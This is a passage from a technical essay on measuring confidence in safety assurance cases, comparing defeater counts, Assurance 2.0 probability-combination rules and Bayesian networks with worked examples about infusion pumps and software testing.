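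For a safety case, though, taking the lower rank has a serious drawback, because it gives the assessor no warning that small doubts have accumulated. Twenty independent subclaims, each with probability 0.95, have a joint probability of only 0.36, so at least one is probably false. If each has rank 3/4 instead, the combination also has rank 3/4. The engineers depart from Cohen by pooling the doubts. Twenty subclaims at 3|4 with no doubts in common combine to 60|80, so the assessor can at least see that twenty doubts remain open.

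The measures also respond differently to more of the same evidence. Goodenough and colleagues consider a claim about a system's failure rate that needs 15,000 successful tests. Once the system has passed them, the defeater is eliminated, and passing 30,000 would not raise the score. The extra tests would raise a Bayesian's confidence, because a system that fails on one demand in 5,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 15,000 tests but only about a 0.25% chance of passing 30,000. Goodenough and colleagues could capture this difference by stating a stronger claim with its own defeater, but the score for the original claim would not change.

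Cohen (2002) argued in *Bayesianism Versus Baconianism in the Evaluation of Medical Diagnoses* that Bayesian and Baconian probability do not conflict when each is used in its legitimate role. In the pump example, an insurer covering a hundred pumps can sensibly use 0.95, while an assessor who has to approve one of them can sensibly treat 0|n as a warning.

### Where the count misleads

Some doubts matter far more than others. Suppose two pumps face the same four doubts. Three each have a probability of 0.001 of being true, and the fourth, that the alarm does not work, has a probability of 0.2. The first pump's developers have eliminated the three unlikely doubts, while the second pump's developers have eliminated the doubt about the alarm and two of the unlikely ones. Both pumps score 3|4, although the first pump's remaining doubt is 200 times as likely to be true as the second's.

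Goodenough and colleagues concede that the score should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, but left the problem to a later report. Weighting defeaters by likelihood would require the probabilities that the count was supposed to do without. Cohen's theory contains a better answer, because it puts the most important variable first. On a scale like his, the first pump would stay at the lowest grade until its developers dealt with the alarm. Assessors would have to agree on which doubts matter most, but they would not need a probability for each one.

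A score also depends on how the author divides up the doubts. The four-block program has only two paths, so Goodenough and colleagues could have argued that neither path contains an egregious error. The same successful test would then eliminate one of two defeaters, and the score for the rebutting defeaters would be 1|2 instead of 3|4, even though the remaining problem in both versions is that nobody has run block 3.

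An author can exploit this to raise a score by dividing eliminated doubts into smaller ones. A claim with one eliminated doubt and one open doubt scores 1|2, but it scores 10|11 if the author divides the eliminated doubt into ten. The best response is to ignore the total and look at the remaining doubts, but their number can change too. Dividing the keypad's open doubt about unusual operators into separate doubts about their training, eyesight and tiredness changes the score from 4|6 to 4|8 and raises the number of open doubts from two to four. Counting is not the only method with this problem, since probabilities can also depend on how analysts divide up hazards.

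When an assessor with a score of 9|10 thinks of an eleventh doubt, the score becomes 9|11. Her confidence has gone down even though she has learned something. This is less odd than it sounds, because she now has another reason to doubt the claim, and the old score was higher only because she had missed it. A Bayesian who had not allowed for such a doubt would also lower the claim's probability.

More worryingly, the score can discourage teams from searching thoroughly for doubts. A team that lists ten doubts, eliminates them all and stops scores 10|10, or total confidence, while a more thorough team that lists twenty and eliminates eighteen scores 18|20. The first team should at least have to list the possibility that its search was incomplete, but that only lowers its score to 10|11, which is still a higher proportion than 18|20.

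The count also gives the same score to a doubt that nobody has investigated and to one that has turned out to be true. If nobody has run block 3, the rebutting defeaters score 3|4. If someone runs it and it crashes, they still score 3|4 because the fourth defeater remains, but the probability that the program is free of egregious errors falls from 0.999 to zero. The developers have to respond to the crash, so the score should soon change, but until then a reader who sees only the score can't tell that the claim is false.

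Other doubts are matters of degree, and Goodenough and Weinstock, two of the inventors of the count, used ordinary probability for one they could calculate. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) considers a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them. The claim is that the third side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. One defeater is that the real measurements may differ too much from the ideal ones. If the two sides are accurate to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, the third side is within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66% confidence. Recording this defeater as open would be correct but would hide how far the claim falls short. The calculation also shows where to improve the case, since most of the error comes from the angle.

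Finally, a count of eliminated doubts cannot be used to calculate an expected loss. Suppose that delaying a pump to remove any dangerous fault would cost £1 million, and that releasing it with such a fault would cost £100 million. On expected cost, the delay is worth it if the probability of a fault is above 1%, but no value of i|n corresponds to that threshold.

Goodenough and colleagues respond by putting the probability inside the claim. The developers could claim that the probability of a dangerous fault is below 0.5%, which would put the expected loss below £500,000, and the assessor could then count the doubts about that claim. This works well if the list of doubts is good and all of them have been eliminated. If only nine of ten have been eliminated (9|10), however, the assessor has to read the remaining doubt to decide whether it could push the probability above 1%.

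Ordinary probabilities are not necessarily the only measures that can guide decisions. Levi notes that in the late 1940s G. L. S. Shackle proposed a measure for choosing investments, which he called potential surprise, with a structure much like that of Cohen's measure. But Shackle's measure uses degrees of surprise, which a count of doubts does not provide.

### When two counts can be compared

An assessor can safely compare two counts if they concern the same claim and the same list of doubts, and if one argument has eliminated every doubt the other has and at least one more. For example, if a second test of the four-block program runs block 3 successfully, the score for the rebutting defeaters rises from 3|4 to 4|4, and the argument is better.

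Even when two scores count doubts from the same list, they don't show which doubts remain. A test that runs blocks 1, 3 and 4 scores 3|4, just like the one that runs blocks 1, 2 and 4. The two tests leave different doubts, so to compare them someone would have to judge whether an error is more likely in block 2 or block 3. Together the tests would score 4|4, but nobody could work that out from the two scores alone.

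If two teams have assessed the same claim about the same system with different lists of doubts, they can merge the lists and score both arguments again. Suppose one team scores 10|10 and the other 18|20, and the first team's ten doubts are all among the eighteen that the second team eliminated. On the merged list of twenty, the first team's score drops to 10|20 and the second team's stays at 18|20, so the two scores can be compared fairly. Two different systems usually have no common list of doubts, so a pump at 9|10 may be more or less trustworthy than a reactor at 7|10.

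All of these comparisons require the lists of doubts, from which anyone can work out the scores. Goodenough and colleagues call the denominator "not so interesting". An assessor who sees only the keypad's score of 4|6 knows that two doubts are left. If she also reads that they are about unusual operators and unusual conditions, she can ask for a trial with the nurses who will use the device, on a night shift if that is when they will use it.

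## Assigning probabilities to premises and combining them

Counting eliminated doubts gives a likely doubt the same weight as a far-fetched one. Probabilities can reflect the difference. In Assurance 2.0, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, assessors check the logic of the argument, work through its defeaters, and only then use probabilities to quantify the remaining uncertainty. They recommend this last step as "an additional tool" and keep the first two as the main test of a case.

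### Logic and defeaters before numbers

Software can do part of the logical check by confirming that an argument is valid. In Assurance 2.0, this means little more than that the diagram has a single top claim, everything connects to it, and every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. Only people can judge whether the argument is sound. For each step, they read the written justification and decide whether the subclaims and sideclaim together entail the claim above. The argument about hazards A and B fails this check if its sideclaim is missing.

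While a reviewer's defeater is unanswered, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby still call the claim "unsupported" even when the reviewer turns out to be right, since a defeater need not show that the claim is false. Assessors assign probabilities only after they have settled every defeater or accepted it as residual doubt. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) let assessors examine either the logic or the defeaters first, as long as they finish both.

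They suspect that other methods produce implausible figures because one number measures both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In their procedure, a missing hazard stops the assessment instead of slightly lowering the result.

Under this procedure, assessors accept a premise as true when they judge that no credible new information would change the decision, and they may then give it a probability of 0.8. These judgments are hard to reconcile, because someone who sees a one-in-five chance that a premise is false has probably not met the standard for accepting it. A low probability at this stage is therefore a good reason to reopen the earlier layers, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect that to happen sometimes.

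Assessors or other experts start at the bottom of the diagram by estimating the probability that each assumption is true, using past experience where they have it. Assigning probabilities to evidence takes more work than assigning them to assumptions.

### What a piece of evidence contributes

Bloomfield and Rushby attach evidence to an argument in two steps. They first make a *measured* claim about what the evidence is, for example that a set of tests achieved a specified level of code coverage. From this they infer a *useful* claim about what the evidence means for safety, for example that the software contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. This inference needs a theory of why that kind of testing would expose unreachable code.

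People can easily skip this step without noticing. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The counts covered only aircraft that had survived. They showed 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The measured claim should have been that an aircraft can take heavy damage to the fuselage and still return, which leads easily to the statistician Abraham Wald's advice to put armour where the holes were not.

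Confidence in the useful claim C, given the evidence E, is the posterior probability P(C|E). This can be high for a bad reason, namely that the assessor already believed C and the evidence added almost nothing. To find out how much the evidence added, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures. One comes from I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing:

log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

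The measure compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The evidence multiplies the odds on the claim by the ratio inside the logarithm. In the table, C is the claim that an infusion pump's software has no dangerous fault, and E is a passed test. The numbers are illustrative, and the logarithms are base 10.

| Test | P(C) before the test | P(pass) if C is true | P(pass) if C is false | P(C) after a pass | Good's measure |
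|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test, trusted software | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.954 | 0.04 |
| Searching test, trusted software | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.997 | 1.30 |
| Searching test, unfamiliar software | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.30 |

Passing the lenient test adds little confidence, because faulty software would pass it nine times in ten. A pass moves the odds only from 19:1 to about 21:1, so the posterior of 0.954 is high mainly because the prior was already high. Passing the searching test multiplies the odds by almost 20, but for unfamiliar software the posterior is still only 0.69 because the assessor started with so little confidence.

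Confirmation measures can rank the same evidence differently. John Maynard Keynes proposed log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ], which compares the posterior with the prior directly. This measure gives 0.02 for the searching test on trusted software and 0.08 for weak evidence that lifts a claim from 0.5 to 0.6. Good's measure reverses the ranking, giving 1.30 for the searching test and 0.18 for the weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby know that the measures can disagree, but expect them to agree when confirmation is strong. The measures disagree here because a claim that starts at 0.95 can rise only slightly, which keeps Keynes's measure small. Many safety claims start high, so an assessor who uses only one measure would do better with Good's.

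The same reasoning shows why more of the same evidence soon adds little. Suppose a pump has passed a thousand tests and we are now 99% sure it will pass the next thousand. Passing them can multiply the probability of the claim by at most 1/0.99, a relative increase of about 1%. A second item of evidence raises the probability most when it is unlikely given the first item alone, but likely given both the first item and the claim. After a long run of tests, a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, is more likely to meet this condition.

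Assessors who dislike precise figures can use words. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale on which "very confident" stands for 0.99, "confident" for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5 and "surprised" for 0.1. They advise against using any numerical value of a confirmation measure as a rigid pass mark. Once assessors accept the evidence, they use the posterior probability in the rest of the calculation. The lenient test would therefore contribute 0.954, which overstates its value as evidence, unless somebody had already rejected it as uninformative.

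### Six results from the same three premises

Suppose a step rests on three premises with probabilities 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby list several ways to combine them, with results from 0.55 to 0.997.

| What the result measures | Rule | Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all three premises hold | Sum of doubts | None (this is the worst case) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
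| Whether all three premises hold | Product | The premises are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Whether all three premises hold | Conditional chain | The assessor can estimate each premise given the earlier ones | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Whether at least one premise holds, when any one is enough | Full overlap | The weaker premises add nothing | The largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Whether at least one premise holds, when any one is enough | Product of doubts | The premises fail independently | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |
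| Whether the claim holds in the one case that applies | Weighted partition | The cases do not overlap and cover everything | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |

In the last row, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are each case's share of the total risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also report 0.865, but their calculation swaps the last two premises, which would give 0.86. With equal weights, the result is the average, 0.85.

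These formulas do not all estimate the same quantity, although the paper's own table lists them together as approaches to confidence in the parent claim. Imagining 100 equally likely scenarios shows why. The first premise is false in 10 of them, the second in 15 and the third in 20, but these figures don't show how much the failures overlap.

Suppose three premises fail in 10, 15 and 20 of 100 equally likely scenarios. If no two premises fail in the same scenario, there are 45 scenarios with a failure, and all three premises hold in the other 55. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 20 scenarios, and all three premises hold in the other 80. The probability that all three hold is therefore between 0.55 and 0.8, however the failures depend on one another. These limits are called Fréchet bounds.

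Fréchet bounds also apply to the chance that *at least one* premise holds. If the failures overlap as much as possible, all three premises fail together in 10 scenarios and at least one holds in the other 90. If all three never fail together, at least one holds in all 100. The chance that at least one holds is therefore between 0.9 and 1. The chance that all three hold is at most 0.8, reached when the failures overlap fully, so the two ranges do not meet. The 0.9 in the table is not an estimate of the chance that all three hold.

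The conditional chain gives a higher probability than the product because the premises in this example support one another. The second premise has a probability of 0.85 on its own but 0.89 if the first is true, perhaps because the same team did both pieces of work and one success suggests that the team is competent. Some premises are already worded to include the condition, such as "the alarm sounds whenever the pump detects a blockage". If the assessor's estimates of 0.85 and 0.8 already assumed that the earlier premises were true, the plain product, 0.612, would be correct.

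Two premises can also unintentionally depend on the same part of a system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a computer on which no task can take another's processor time and no task can overwrite another's memory. These properties are logically separate, but one operating-system kernel may enforce both. If faults in the kernel are the only threat, and each property has a probability of 0.9, the probability that both hold is 0.9, whereas multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.81.

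### When confidence should rise

The product of doubts applies to what Bloomfield and Rushby call diversity. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby picture every way the claim could be false as a dot in a rectangle. Testing removes 95% of the dots. If static analysis is independent of testing, it removes 90% of the remaining dots, leaving 0.5% of the original number. Confidence in the claim is then 99.5%.

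They still treat both subclaims as logically required, and they reject the view that an assessor who dislikes one line of support can simply use the other. But their calculation gives the probability that at least one line succeeds, which makes sense only if each line, when it succeeds, rules out every way the claim could be false. Testing and static analysis can do that here because both address unreachable code anywhere in the program. Multiplying the doubts would give a badly wrong result for a list of hazards, because showing that hazard B is under control doesn't show that hazard A is.

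The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the subclaims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby write that there is more opportunity to violate this assumption when confidence is low. With two subclaims at 49%, the product of doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%. At 95% and 90%, the range is narrower, from 95% to 100%. But doubt is what matters in a safety case, and it could still be as high as 5%, ten times the calculated 0.5%.

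### Ten hazards and an average

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the weighted partition for arguments that divide a claim over hazards, components or operating conditions. In their example, hazard 1 alone accounts for 60% of the risk, hazard 2 alone for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards at once, for 10%. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, confidence in the overall claim is 90.5%.

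Suppose instead that a pump has ten equally serious hazards and that each mitigation works with probability 0.9, so the average is also 0.9. If the mitigations are independent, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the pump probably has at least one uncontrolled hazard. Without any assumption about dependence, that chance could be anything from 0 to 0.9. The average equals the top of that range, which applies only if the ten mitigations all succeed or fail together.

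A weighted average of the premises' probabilities can overstate the chance that they all hold, but never understate it. The average is never below the smallest probability, and the chance that every premise holds is never above it. In the example with three premises, the smallest probability is 0.8, and both averages, 0.85 and 0.865, are higher.

The 0.9 is still correct as the expected share of working mitigations, nine out of ten, whether or not they are independent. If each uncontrolled hazard would cost £1 million, the mitigations reduce the expected loss from £10 million to £1 million, which is what an insurer would want to know.

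It is also the probability that the pump is safe if exactly one of the ten hazards can ever arise and nobody knows which. Bloomfield and Rushby derive their formula from the law of total probability, which requires cases where exactly one applies. For example, the weather for a single flight might be only one of clear, wet or icy. But a pump in daily use faces all of its hazards over its life, so the claim "this pump is safe" is true only if every mitigation works.

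### Multiplying by the sideclaim

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence in the subclaims, however it was calculated, by confidence in the sideclaim. They also allow a factor for the strength of the inference. For a step with one subclaim at 0.8, a sideclaim at 0.9 and an inference factor of 0.95, confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

The multiplication assumes that the truth of the sideclaim does not affect the probability of the subclaim. For example, a sideclaim might require the testers to measure coverage on the code that runs, not on the source code. If they measured it on the source code, confidence in both the sideclaim and the useful claim is zero, although they may well have achieved the coverage they reported.

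When all the premises must hold, the sideclaim counts as another premise. If an assessor is 95% sure that the list of hazards is complete, the product falls from 0.612 to 0.581. This estimate is cautious because a system can be safe even if the list is incomplete. The missing hazard may be trivial, or another mitigation may happen to cover it.

The same multiplication can give too low a figure when the evidence is diverse. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% for testing and static analysis combined by a supposed 90% confidence that the two are diverse and independent enough. They get 89.5%, which they take as a sign that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But testing alone gave 95%, and doubt about whether static analysis is independent of it does not make the testing less trustworthy. The assessor still has the 95% even if the two methods overlap completely. Allowing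 for this gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. The plain multiplication is right only if a false sideclaim would remove all the support, as it would if neither method were suitable for finding unreachable code.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their rules

Until 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby used only the product and the sum of doubts. They defended the product by arguing that every claim in a sound case is true, so an assessor who judges one subclaim already takes the others for granted, and the resulting figure is "really" a conditional probability. They offered the sum of doubts to anyone who found this too aggressive, and in 2022 they supposed that reasonable estimates would lie between the two. The conditional chain in their newer example falls outside that range. It gives 0.761, well above the product of 0.612, because premises that support one another are more likely to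 be true together.

In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their earlier paper withdrawing both rules for general use. The December 2025 version of their report, released in spring 2026, gives the reasons. One is that the figures keep falling towards the top of an argument, so confidence in the top claim is always very low. In the 2022 report, a step with five subclaims and a sideclaim, each at 0.9, came out at 0.53 by the product and 0.40 by the sum of doubts.

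Confidence falls further across a whole assurance case. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, found an average of 110 items of evidence per argument in six published arguments. If each of 110 items has a probability of 0.99, multiplying the probabilities gives a confidence of 0.33, while adding the doubts of 0.01 each gives 1.1, which leaves no confidence.

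Both rules also take little account of how an argument works. The product rule multiplies the probabilities of all the premises at the bottom, however the author has grouped them. Removing a premise raises the result. For example, the product rises from 0.612 to 0.765 without the premise at 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby replied to this objection in 2024 that an argument missing a necessary premise would fail the logical check. That is right, but adding evidence still cannot raise the result under either rule. If a developer backs up testing with static analysis, the analysis enters the product as one more premise that might be wrong.

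This last objection is the best reason for the change. The objection about low figures is weaker. If a claim needs 110 independent premises, each with a 1% chance of being false, then 0.33 is the correct probability that they are all true. An assessor who finds that absurdly low has to show that the premises are dependent or that the claim could hold without some of them. Switching to an average raises the figure without evidence of either.

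Bloomfield and Rushby still use the product for steps in which each premise builds on the one before. They also recommend both of the old rules as a supplementary check, because a single weak premise or a long list of premises sharply lowers the result, which shows where to investigate.

### Choosing a rule for a step

An assessor can usually find the right combination rule by supposing that one premise is false and the others are true, then asking how this affects the claim the premises support.

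- If the claim no longer follows, the premises must all hold. The conditional chain is best if the assessor can estimate the conditional probabilities, and the product will do if there is good reason to think the premises independent. Otherwise the honest answer is the range from the sum of doubts to the smallest premise, here 0.55 to 0.8.
- If another premise establishes the whole claim without help, the support is diverse. The product of doubts fits methods that fail independently. If the assessor cannot defend independence, the largest single figure is a safe minimum.
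- If the claim fails only in the cases that the premise covered, and only one case will ever apply, the weighted partition fits.

By this test, a list of hazards that are all present belongs under the first rule, although Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating hazards as a partition. When assessors don't know how the premises depend on one another, Bloomfield and Rushby advise trying the alternatives to see how much the result changes. They recommend a Bayesian network for more complicated dependence.

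The choice also affects which premise developers should spend money on improving. Suppose they can raise the probability of one of the three premises by 0.05. If all three must hold and are independent, improving the weakest helps slightly more, giving a result of 0.650, compared with 0.646 for improving the strongest. Bloomfield and Rushby were describing this kind of argument when they called confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. If each premise is enough on its own and they overlap fully, improving the strongest raises the result from 0.9 to 0.95, but improving the weakest has no effect.

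Bloomfield and Rushby warned in 2024 that the absolute values from their earlier rules had little significance and were mainly useful for comparing arguments. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, chose Assurance 2.0 for the same reason, although they doubted that anyone could yet obtain a reliable absolute figure. But even a comparison requires the right rule for combining probabilities. For example, suppose one argument for a claim has ten premises at 0.9 and another has two at 0.85. Averaging ranks the longer argument higher, at 0.9 to 0.85. If the premises are independent and must all hold, their probabilities should be multiplied, and the shorter argument ranks much higher, at 0.72 to 0.35.

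In Chris Hobbs and Martin Lloyd's method, as described by Diemert and Weber, the assessor chooses a "noisy-AND" or a "noisy-OR" at each step and gives each premise a weight. In a noisy-AND, the weight is how much less likely the claim becomes if only that premise is false. With full weights, independent premises and no other source of doubt, the noisy-AND gives 0.612 for the three premises, the same as multiplying their probabilities. The noisy-OR gives 0.997, the same as multiplying their doubts and subtracting the result from 1. Halving the third premise's weight, which suits a premise that matters but is not essential, raises the noisy-AND result to 0.69. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes replacing the single probability with three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

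Diemert and Weber estimate that assessing an argument with about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on which of three methods the assessor uses (Assurance 2.0 is not among them). They assume that default settings are enough for about four in five steps, based on earlier work in which 21% of steps needed a custom rule.

These hours are modelled rather than measured. The model assumes five minutes for each judgement of evidence, which accounts for at least 11 of the hours. It assumes 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine premises, which is very little time to find out whether two premises depend on the same kernel.

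## Modelling dependence between premises with a Bayesian network

Two premises that rely on the same kernel can fail together. The conditional chain allows for this, but only if the assessor can estimate how likely each premise is given all the earlier ones, which soon becomes hard. A Bayesian network divides this estimate into smaller judgements. Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini (1995) recommended such networks in *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* as a way to state complex arguments rigorously and still draw them clearly.

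### Nodes, arcs and tables

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is an uncertain variable. An arc, or arrow, runs from one node (the parent) to another when the probability of the second depends directly on the first. Each node with parents has a table that gives its probability for every combination of their values, and a node without parents has a single prior probability.

Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example about software testing. Engineers write a specification and derive two things from it, the system and the test oracle that judges whether the system's outputs are right. The specification can be wrong, in the sense that it misstates what the users need. It can also be more or less testable, meaning that tests derived from it are more or less likely to reveal whether it is correct. These are all the probabilities in the network:

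| Variable | Parents' values | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Specification is correct | none | 99% |
| Testability is high | Specification correct | 95% |
| Testability is high | Specification incorrect | 20% |
| System is correct | Specification correct | 99% |
| System is correct | Specification incorrect | 50% |
| Oracle is correct | Specification correct, testability high | 99% |
| Oracle is correct | Specification correct, testability low | 70% |
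| Oracle is correct | Specification incorrect, testability high | 2% |
| Oracle is correct | Specification incorrect, testability low | 1% |
| System passes its tests | System correct, oracle correct | 100% |
| System passes its tests | System correct, oracle faulty | 50% |
| System passes its tests | System incorrect, oracle correct | 5% |
| System passes its tests | System incorrect, oracle faulty | 30% |

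The absence of an arc between the system and the oracle also represents a claim about dependence. Once someone knows the state of the specification and its testability, learning that the system is correct gives them no further information about the oracle. Without that knowledge, the system's correctness is considerable evidence about the oracle, because both were derived from the specification.

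The missing arcs also reduce the number of probabilities needed. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible combinations, and listing their probabilities directly would take 31 numbers, whereas the network needs 13. The probability of one combination is the product of one entry from each table. For example, the probability that everything is in order and the system passes is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1, or about 92%. To update on an observation, such as a failed test, we add up the probabilities of the combinations that fit it and find what share of that total comes from combinations with the property of interest. This is Bayes' theorem, and programs such as Hugin, which Bloomfield and Rushby used, do the calculation.

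### The testing network by hand

To work out how likely an incorrect system is to pass its tests, we can first count the incorrect systems in a million imaginary projects. The specification is correct in 990,000 of them, and 1% of those (9,900) still produce an incorrect system. The specification is wrong in the other 10,000, and half of those (5,000) produce an incorrect system, for a total of 14,900.

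Averaged over high and low testability, the oracle is correct in 97.55% of the projects with a correct specification (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70) and in 1.2% of the others (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.01).

| Specification | Oracle | Incorrect systems | Chance of passing | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 9,657 | 5% | 483 |
| Correct | Faulty | 243 | 30% | 73 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 60 | 5% | 3 |
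| Incorrect | Faulty | 4,940 | 30% | 1,482 |
| All | | 14,900 | 13.7% | 2,041 |

So an incorrect system passes with probability 13.7%. Nearly three-quarters of the incorrect systems that pass come from the 1% of projects with a wrong specification, where the error has usually made both the system and the oracle faulty. If an assessor kept the overall 3.4% chance of a faulty oracle but treated it as independent of the system's faults, the probability of an incorrect system passing would be only 5.9%.

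Updating also works against the direction of the arrows. About 27,300 of the million systems fail their tests, and 53% of those are correct. A failed test raises the probability that the oracle is faulty from 3.4% to 66% and the probability that the specification is wrong from 1% to 22%, so a faulty oracle is the more likely explanation.

Bloomfield and Rushby then require high testability before testing starts, which lowers the chance that an incorrect system passes to 7.6%. They introduce testability because they expect it to improve the oracle, but with these tables it works almost entirely by screening out bad specifications. The requirement excludes the 80% of wrong specifications that have low testability, along with 5% of the correct ones. The chance that an incorrect system passes falls only from 5.6% to 5.3% when the specification is correct, and from 29.7% to 29.5% when it is wrong.

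### The published figures do not match the tables

Most of these results differ from the ones that Bloomfield and Rushby report.

| Probability that… | Published | Recomputed | Published, testability high | Recomputed, testability high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.70% | 13.33% | 7.58% |
| a correct system passes | 98.53% | 98.53% | 99.45% | 99.45% |
| a system that passed is correct | 99.49% | 99.79% | 99.85% | 99.91% |
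| a system that failed is correct | 59.21% | 52.96% | 36.33% | 34.86% |

The first published figure, 33%, cannot be right. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time if the oracle is correct and 30% of the time if the oracle is faulty, so the overall figure is a weighted average of the two and cannot exceed 30%.

Changing the 30% entry to six-sevenths, or about 86%, reproduces all eight published values to the last printed digit. Six-sevenths is 30 divided by 35, so one guess is that somebody typed 30 for "pass" and 5 for "fail" and the software rescaled the pair to add up to one.

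A smaller mismatch is that Bloomfield and Rushby first describe the network without testability, but their published 98.53% requires the four-entry oracle table, so testability must already have been in the model. The oracle they first describe is correct 95% of the time when the specification is correct and 2% of the time when it is wrong. With that oracle, a correct system would pass 97.26% of the time and an incorrect one 14.05%.

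The published figures are in the 29 December 2025 version of the report. Bloomfield and Rushby posted version R2 in March 2026, and its abstract mentions no correction.

The error puts no real system at risk, since Bloomfield and Rushby say that their inputs were "plucked from the air". They also say that the relationships matter more than the values, and some of the relationships still hold after the correction. Requiring high testability still helps, and a rejected system is still more likely than not to be correct. Their remark that testing has "rather poor evidential weight" is too strong, because a pass multiplies the odds that the system is correct by about 7, not by the 3 that the published figures imply (0.86 instead of 0.47 on Good's measure).

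This error should worry an assessor because it is easy to miss. The probability that a system which passed is correct rises only from 99.49% to 99.79%, and both figures are high mainly because the prior was already 98.5%. But the probability that the system is incorrect falls from 0.51% to 0.21%, a factor of 2.4.

A probability that averages over a parent must lie between the smallest and largest entries being averaged. Checking this would have exposed the 33% as an error immediately. Recomputing one output by hand, as above, takes a few minutes for a network of this size. Larger networks need more systematic testing. *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (2013) describes how the builders of a military network, which covered Scud missile batteries among other things, worked with experts on test scenarios that each fixed the state of every evidence variable. The builders kept the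 scenarios so that they could rerun them whenever the network changed. They warn that experts may struggle to judge what the network should do in unusual cases, and that the number of possible cases becomes very large once the modules are joined together.

### When two lines of argument share a doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their network from Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), which studied how much confidence a second, different line of argument, or "leg", adds. Adding a leg is a common remedy for doubt. A British defence standard, for instance, suggested one leg based on logical proof and another on statistical testing.

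The claim is that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In the testing leg, the system handles *n* demands and an oracle reports no failures. In the verification leg, engineers verify the system against its specification. Littlewood and Wright make two deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification. With a correct oracle, a system whose true failure probability is *s* passes the tests with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

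In the first example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. A system built to a correct specification has a 50% chance of being perfect, and one built to a wrong specification has a 20% chance. Imperfect systems fail on one demand in 1,000 on average. Verification against a correct specification rejects 10% of perfect systems and passes 10% of imperfect ones. The testers run 4,602 demands, which would give 99% confidence in the claim under simpler assumptions with a flawless oracle.

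Before any evidence, the doubt in the claim is 0.21. The middle row below gives the doubts Littlewood and Wright report once both legs succeed. The other two rows come from applying their formula to the same example with different amounts of overlap between errors in the specification and errors in the oracle.

| Errors in specification and oracle | Chance both are wrong | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
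|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 0.12 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| Partly shared | 10% | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Always occur together | 20% | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.104 |

In the middle row, verification reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062, although the proof may be expensive. Multiplying the two doubts, as the rule for diverse evidence does, would give 0.009. Even in the first row the product is too low, at 0.008 instead of 0.032. One reason is that the doubt after each leg already includes the assessor's favourable starting opinion of the system, so multiplying counts that opinion twice.

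About 94% of the doubt left in the middle row comes from the case where the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Neither leg can detect that case, and more of the same evidence does not help. An endless run of successful tests would leave the doubt at about 0.065, slightly higher than after 4,602 tests.

In the last row, a successful verification counterintuitively raises the doubt from 0.088 to 0.104 because of the assumptions in this example. A system built to a correct specification passes verification only half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), while one built to a wrong specification always passes, so a pass doubles the odds that the specification is wrong. If the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is, the successful tests also lose much of their value as evidence.

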